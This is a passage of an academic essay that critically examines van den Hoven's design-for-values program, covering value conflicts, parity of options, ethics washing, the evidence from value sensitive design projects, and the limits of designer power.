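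Van den Hoven cannot easily stay neutral on whether technical fixes solve moral problems, because he defines responsible innovation as expanding the feasible options for solving them. A fix that solves none is not responsible innovation by his own definition. Some fixes probably solve moral problems and others do not. An innovation solves the problem when it gives the people on each side what they had a claim to, but not when it meets only a conveniently narrow version of that claim.

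A different worry is that people lose something valuable when technology spares them hard choices. Frank (2019), in *What Do We Have to Lose?*, tests this worry by imagining a "moral Shangri-La" where a drug helps people feel for distant earthquake victims and a keyboard that detects stress distracts its user from writing a malicious email. People there behave well with little effort, but they might stop examining their consciences and customs, and so stop discovering new values or noticing new kinds of harm. Frank takes this possibility seriously but rejects the idea that moral struggle is valuable as a catalyst for moral progress.

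This helps van den Hoven only up to a point. Frank assumes the technologies work and promote the right values, which leaves aside the question of whose values to build in. Many of these technologies also change how people feel and choose, whereas van den Hoven's innovations change what people can do. In one of Frank's examples, a man named Jaap believes he ought to attend a protest in the United States but cannot afford the flight. A cheaper ticket would relieve him without weakening his belief that he should go.

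Moral struggle can be a sign that something in a workplace needs to change. Frank describes nurses who know what they ought to do but cannot do it because of lack of time, reluctant supervisors or hospital policy. Their distress sometimes leads them to become whistleblowers. An app that eased this distress would remove a reason to complain without changing the hospital, while a change in staffing might remove the conflict itself.

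### Before the innovation arrives

The duty to innovate requires people to work on a future solution, but it gives no guidance on which obligation to break today. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* describes governments that had to slow infections and prevent mass unemployment, and to trace infected people while respecting their privacy. It argues that some of these dilemmas were false, because a creative solution existed, and that others resulted from earlier bad decisions, such as cuts to health budgets. That is a good reason to prepare for the next pandemic, but ministers cannot undo old budget cuts during a pandemic.

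Van den Hoven does recognize ways of handling value conflicts besides innovation. In 2025 he and his co-authors listed three: designers can rank the options and take the best, accept an option that is good enough on every value, or respecify the requirements so that they no longer clash.

*Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (Kozlovski, 2022) discusses van de Poel's work on biofuels, which shows how respecification can fill the gap. First-generation biofuels emit less greenhouse gas, which helps future generations, but they compete with food crops and raise prices for people alive now. Fuels made from algae and bacteria would end the conflict, but researchers are still developing them. Van de Poel therefore changes the requirement from no competition with food to as little competition as possible, which second-generation biofuels can meet. This may well be the best available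 choice, but it resolves the conflict partly by weakening a requirement that protects people who struggle to afford food, and their claim is just as strong while the better fuels are being developed.

Under van den Hoven's principle, people have a duty to make it possible to meet both obligations later. This suggests that they should avoid choices now that would rule that out, although he does not draw this conclusion. For instance, a government could support second-generation biofuels for a few years without guaranteeing their producers a market for decades.

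Kozlovski illustrates the difficulty of ranking the options with a simplified comparison of two nuclear reactors. One scores 8 for security and 4 for sustainability, and the other scores 3 and 9. Points for security cannot be converted into points for sustainability, so adding them up would be meaningless. If a security score of 3 is unacceptable, the first reactor is the better choice. If both reactors are acceptable, neither may be better overall. They are not equally good either, since a committee would not be indifferent between two such different reactors. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, Kozlovski says that the reactors are "on a par".

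Chang holds that in such a case the existing reasons cannot settle the choice, and more analysis will not help. People can then create a new reason by committing themselves, just as promising to meet a friend for lunch creates a reason to turn up. A society might commit itself to a green identity and so make the sustainable reactor the rational choice for it. A commitment counts only between options that the other reasons have not ruled out, so people cannot use it to justify whatever they like.

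Parity gives stakeholders a clear role. Kozlovski accepts that designers shouldn't treat people's preferences as proof of what is right. But when the remaining options are all acceptable and on a par, the preferences of those affected can reveal what the group is prepared to commit to. Manders-Huits's objection would then apply to deciding which options are acceptable, but not to choosing among them.

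Some philosophers dispute that parity exists. Even if it does, a design team may be unable to tell whether two options are on a par or whether it stopped looking for reasons too soon. A company that already had a favorite would find it convenient to call the options "on a par". Parity also doesn't remove the need to innovate, since a reactor that was both secure and sustainable would be better than either of these two. But it may affect how people innovate. Engineers could try to make the first reactor more sustainable or the second more secure, and those two research programs might also be on a par.

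Conflicts between groups also raise the question of who should make the commitment. The values hierarchy can help locate such conflicts, as Verma and colleagues (2026) propose for fusion energy, but the two sides still have to settle them. Kozlovski admits that writers on parity have not properly worked out whose commitment should count, and suggests that the people the design affects should make it. Kozlovski's example is a social media newsfeed that could either expose users to opposing opinions or show them posts they are likely to agree with. The company could commit itself to one version, each user could choose, or, if the effects reach all of society, the public or its government could decide. But users can choose only if the company gives them the option.

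## Ethics washing and the neglect of power

A company that runs a newsfeed can announce a set of values and then leave the newsfeed unchanged. Some critics say this happens because nobody has shown engineers how to turn a principle into a product. Others suspect companies of wanting a reputation for ethics without the expense. Still others think engineers may be willing to build something better, but managers, investors and markets determine what gets built. Design for values directly addresses the lack of a method. It is much less clear that it helps when a company is insincere or an engineer has no authority.

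### From principles to practice

Companies and public bodies have published many lists of principles for AI. Spiekermann (2021), in *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, cites an analysis of 84 of them, in which the most widely accepted values were transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, accountability and privacy. She also quotes the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's complaint that the hard part of ethics, turning theories and values into good practice, "is kicked down the road like the proverbial can". Bleher and Braun (2023), in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, cite Mittelstadt's view that AI development needs proven methods, common aims, a professional history, robust legal structures and ways to hold professionals to account.

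Van den Hoven's program looks like a reply to this complaint, since its values hierarchy is meant to turn values into design features. In 2025 he and two co-authors presented design for values as a way to close the gap between ethical principles and practical development. But the program supplies only one item on Mittelstadt's list, a method engineers can use to write requirements. It does not give them a professional body that disciplines its members or a court that hears complaints. Van den Hoven could answer that people design those institutions too, but then much of the work falls to legislators.

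Spiekermann thinks lists of values can mislead designers. At her university in Vienna, students considered a system that would track elderly customers' location in a fashion store to help them shop. One group started from a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group had no list and went to the store, where they learned from customers that they mostly wanted help, such as quick access to sales staff, and that privacy mattered less to them once they got that help.

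Two groups of students are weak evidence for a general claim about lists. Spiekermann's own method, value-based engineering, also later reintroduces something like a list. The team checks its ranking of values against the law, which in this case moves privacy back above help. That seems right, because designers need conversations to find what a list leaves out but also need a list to protect what customers might give away too easily. Van den Hoven's work with Aizenberg uses both, combining the European Charter with repeated consultation.

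### The evidence from projects

Advocates of value sensitive design at first had to show only that it was possible. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) sets out the open problems identified at a week-long meeting of 41 researchers in Leiden. Van den Hoven is one of its six authors, though small groups of participants drafted the individual challenges. Batya Friedman and the Delft philosopher Pieter Vermaas wrote the one on evaluation. They recall that many people once thought designers could not work with values explicitly, and that early projects were enough to refute this claim. Between 2000 and 2002, for example, Friedman and others developed a model of informed consent for browser cookies and used it first to criticize existing systems and then to guide new designs.

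Friedman and Vermaas now want to know how well the method works. They call for a collection of projects that includes failures, because design researchers usually present only successes. For each failure, someone would have to find out whether the method was at fault or the designer had applied it badly. Without such a collection, supporters can always blame the designer. Friedman and Vermaas also suggest applying the method to projects that have already failed under ordinary design. This would test van den Hoven's claim about the Dutch patient record much better than the record's failure does.

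*Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) reviews how researchers used the method between 1996 and 2016. Winkler and Spiekermann found 229 contributions and were able to obtain 219. Of these, 106 belonged to related fields and used none of the method's three kinds of investigation (conceptual, empirical and technical). Another 63 only analyzed values, 22 dealt with individual techniques and 11 proposed extensions. In the remaining 17, researchers had developed a technology using all three kinds of investigation.

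The 17 projects ranged from public transport for blind and deaf-blind people to a system for parents to monitor their children. In every project, the researchers proposed technical features to serve the values they had identified. But only four teams reported going back and forth between the investigations, which is meant to let findings from one correct the others. Only three gave a repeatable method for identifying stakeholders. Seven teams recognized that values might conflict, but only one had a structured way of handling such conflicts.

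Winkler and Spiekermann's review examined what teams reported, so it does not demonstrate, as Bleher and Braun claim, that projects fail to identify stakeholders accurately. A team may choose the right people and describe its choice badly. A well-documented project may also do its users no good, and the review's counts don't measure whether any of the 17 technologies served people better than an ordinary design would have. The counts also leave out companies that use the method without publishing. Such companies may be rare, since *Values in Design Methodologies for AI* found only limited use of value sensitive design in the methodologies that practitioners follow, though with some progress in recent years.

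These findings concern the wider family of approaches, not van den Hoven's program in particular. But van de Poel's admission that good, evaluated examples are scarce also applies to Delft. Until someone makes the comparison, the case for design for values rests mainly on argument rather than results.

### Ethics washing

Ethics washing is a separate charge from a shortage of evidence because it alleges bad faith. Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Ethics and Values in Design*, cite Ben Wagner and Elettra Bietti among those who have written about it. Wagner (2018) argues that ethics can help companies escape regulation, because they can offer voluntary commitments of their own choosing in place of binding law. Bietti (2020) also criticizes ethics washing but warns against "ethics bashing", the opposite mistake of dismissing moral philosophy because companies misuse it.

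Wagner's worry is easy to apply to design for values. A company facing a new privacy law could point to its stakeholder workshops and say that the law is unnecessary. It could also quote van den Hoven's complaint that legislation comes too late and too slowly, although he does not conclude that companies should do without it. Given Bietti's warning, critics should ask whether the method makes such abuse easier rather than blame it for every case.

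Design for values makes ethics washing harder in one respect. A general promise to respect privacy commits a company to very little. If the company instead sets a requirement that nobody can read the electricity use of fewer than a hundred homes at a time, an outside engineer can test whether it has kept its word. But the company has to publish the requirement and let the engineer test the system. Otherwise it can write a weak requirement, meet it and advertise the result.

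The same difficulty affects van den Hoven's hope that products will send users honest signals about the values behind them. A company has a reason to send a flattering signal even if it is false, so someone else has to check it. In 2025 he and his co-authors pointed to ethics-based auditing and the continuous monitoring that the EU's AI Act calls for. Both are the right kind of safeguard, but the monitoring comes from legislation.

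Spiekermann's work with a Viennese telemedicine start-up shows how much can depend on a company's management. Students identified 54 ways the platform might violate values and 63 values it might promote, and the team grouped these into 13 clusters. In value-based engineering, executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the clusters. They consider, among other things, whether the system is good for society, whether leaders can accept responsibility for the priorities and whether the company can commit to them in its business mission. If the harms outweigh the benefits, management should not invest. A sincere management could learn a great deal from this exercise, but managers could also complete every step insincerely and put the cheapest values at the top. The final legal check would catch some of this, but only for values that the law protects.

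The Dutch cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij brings the charge closer to van den Hoven's field in *Waardengedreven AI* ("value-driven AI", 2025). She argues that researchers who profit from AI hype without saying what is going wrong are not really driven by values. She calls their approach a form of whitewashing and objects to the close financial ties between companies and universities. But she does not name van den Hoven or Delft, and Donia and Shaw do not accuse them either. Their criticisms describe how others could misuse a program like his, and are not evidence that he or his institute has taken part in such misuse.

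### When designers do not decide

Suppose an engineer writes a moral specification for a smart meter that hides each household's readings, and the supplier's managers reject it because they plan to sell the readings. The engineer has followed design for values, and the readings are still not private. Van den Hoven warns that commercial forces will determine a technology's values if designers do not, but in this case they do so despite a designer's attempt.

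Donia and Shaw reviewed how far writers on ethics in design allow for this. They started from well-known works, traced the works these cited and the works that cited them, and selected approaches that other researchers cited about five or more times a year or otherwise recognized as influential. They excluded variations on existing approaches, which left 18. These include value sensitive design but not van den Hoven's program. They classified each approach by how much agency it assumes designers have. On a high-agency view, design is mainly a technical task that designers lead. On a moderate view, it is a political task in which social groups want different things. On a low-agency view, power lies in the wider culture and its institutions, which shape what designers do.

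Twelve approaches, including value sensitive design, assumed that designers have high agency, six assumed moderate agency, and none assumed low agency. Donia and Shaw also examined 13 critiques of this literature and found only one that took the low-agency view, a 2008 chapter by Feng and Feenberg. Feng and Feenberg argue that culture and history shape what is possible in design, and so influence the product more than the designer or the designer's immediate surroundings do. Even feminist approaches and "design justice", which start from the effects of power on people's lives, did not consider its effects on designers.

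The absence of low-agency approaches is not very surprising, because anyone who gives designers advice has to assume that they can follow it. Donia and Shaw accept this and admit that their own recommendations make the same assumption. Their categories are also coarse. Donia and Shaw classify a paper by Manders-Huits and a co-author as high agency, although it reports the difficulties of two attempts to bring ethical expertise into technical teams. Because they deliberately chose influential texts, their counts show what leading writers assume rather than how much freedom designers have.

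Donia and Shaw's main argument does not depend on the counts. Managers responding to global markets set many of the requirements before any designer thinks about values. In such companies, they write, a strong moral vision for design looks like "wishful thinking". They want designers to treat managers' incentives, fundraising and consumers' expectations as things to change rather than fixed conditions of the job. This is a lot to ask of an employee, particularly as Donia and Shaw also mention that companies monitor, censor and discipline socially conscious designers. Bleher and Braun similarly worry that when ethicists join engineering teams, their advice may lose out to the pursuit of profit.

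Sometimes the decisive power lies outside the designer's company. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* (Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple limits what other companies can build for the iPhone. Some apps got around the restrictions on location data by reading the network addresses of devices connected to the phone and looking up where those devices were. In 2017 Apple blocked access to the addresses, which protected users' privacy but also disabled apps that needed them to provide network services. The developers of those apps could no longer look for what van den Hoven calls option C, a design that kept both the privacy and the service.

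App developers can protest or form coalitions, but Apple decides. In this case its decision protected privacy, probably sooner than thousands of separate developers would have. Since concentrated power can promote good values, the stronger objection to it is that the people who build and use the apps have no vote on which values take priority.

Other critics doubt that better technology is the right place to start. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, repeat other researchers' warning that people who try to build fairness into algorithms can overlook the social, political and economic conditions that produce unfairness. Simon and her co-authors still want computer scientists to make more use of value sensitive design, including its attention to people affected by systems they never use. But they add that better tools have limits, and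 that algorithms should not make every kind of decision.

### Design by people without power

Pozzi and Tacq (2024) make one of the more practical criticisms in *From design intentions to critical practice*, published on the Delft Design for Values Institute's own website. They object that value sensitive design expects designers to settle values at the start, even though many technologies have no clear start. They criticize that approach rather than van den Hoven himself, but he also demands early attention to values.

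Their example is software that estimates a patient's risk of opioid misuse or addiction. It uses the patient's medical history and sometimes other facts, such as a criminal record or an experience of sexual assault. The software grew out of simpler record-keeping systems, so there was no single moment when designers could have built in the right values. Doctors may trust its score over the patient's own account of her drug use. Philosophers call this an epistemic injustice because it wrongs her as someone who knows things and can tell others about them.

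In 2020, van de Poel and colleagues proposed that providers of digital platforms should keep checking whether their platforms still serve important values. Pozzi and Tacq agree in principle, but point out that this is little help when a provider does not check. They want methods that people without formal influence, such as patient activists, can use on existing technologies.

Their model is Turkopticon, a tool for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay and have no right to a minimum wage. Turkopticon adds workers' reviews to the site's interface, so that others can make an informed choice about which tasks to accept, and it puts workers in touch with one another. It does this without Amazon having to adopt new values.

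This adds to van den Hoven's program, which mostly addresses people who already have a place in the design process. But knowing which tasks to avoid does not give workers a minimum wage, and Amazon still runs the site. Turkopticon also depends on workers being able to turn tasks down. A patient usually cannot turn down a risk score, so activists would need a way to influence the doctors or the hospital.

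### Van den Hoven's answers

In *Eight grand challenges*, Friedman and colleagues concede that value sensitive design has "not directly addressed the issue of power". Alan Borning and four others drafted the section on power, while van den Hoven and the other organizers edited the article. The section says that many projects assumed existing policies and laws would support "doing the right thing". It extends the criticism to researchers, who decide which stakeholders to hear and what counts as a finding. It also asks them to recognize when outside forces make the change they want impossible. It ends with questions, including which theories of power the field should adopt.

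Van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp applied a conception of freedom as non-domination to social networks. Critics of Apple's position could use the same conception to object even when Apple exercises its power well. Van den Hoven's program can therefore identify the problem of power, but it lacks a way to make the owner of a network accept a decentralized design that would end the owner's control.

His work on AI partly addresses the critics' concerns. In 2025, he and his co-authors argued that responsible AI often requires changes to the people and institutions around an algorithm. One of their examples is Uber, whose algorithm raised prices when demand rose during an attack in 2014, so richer people could more easily afford to escape. The eventual remedy was a control room where a person could switch off the algorithm in an emergency. This was a sensible change, and work on the algorithm alone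 would not have produced it. But Uber still owned the switch, which shows that an institution can change without changing who is in charge of it.

Van den Hoven has also given an interview about governments as "launching customers", early buyers whose orders give a new product a market, according to the Delft Design for Values Institute's *Design for Values to Get a Better Information Society* (2019). This idea bears directly on Donia and Shaw's objection, because managers have to listen to a large customer. A ministry could refuse to buy any system that failed its moral specifications, and an engineer who argued for meeting them could then cite the contract.

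Governments can have all the buying power they need and still use it badly, however, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed. The state's fraud detection, which relied partly on an AI system, discriminated so widely that the government fell. Public purchasing could help designers resist market pressure, but it gives citizens little protection unless parliament and the courts supervise the purchaser.

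Van den Hoven argued in 2017 that attention to values can be profitable. He wrote that computer users outside Europe were beginning to want products that respected their privacy, which gave Europe a competitive advantage. Google's abandonment of its camera glasses in 2015 suggests that neglecting values can also be expensive. If van den Hoven is right, managers have a selfish reason to accept moral requirements.

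That reason applies only to values that paying customers notice and care about. The patients with misleading opioid scores do not choose the software, and the workers on Mechanical Turk are not the buyers Amazon has to win over. Even for privacy, the advantage van den Hoven describes arose under demanding laws, so the example gives governments more reason to legislate before customers demand it than it gives companies to wait for the market.
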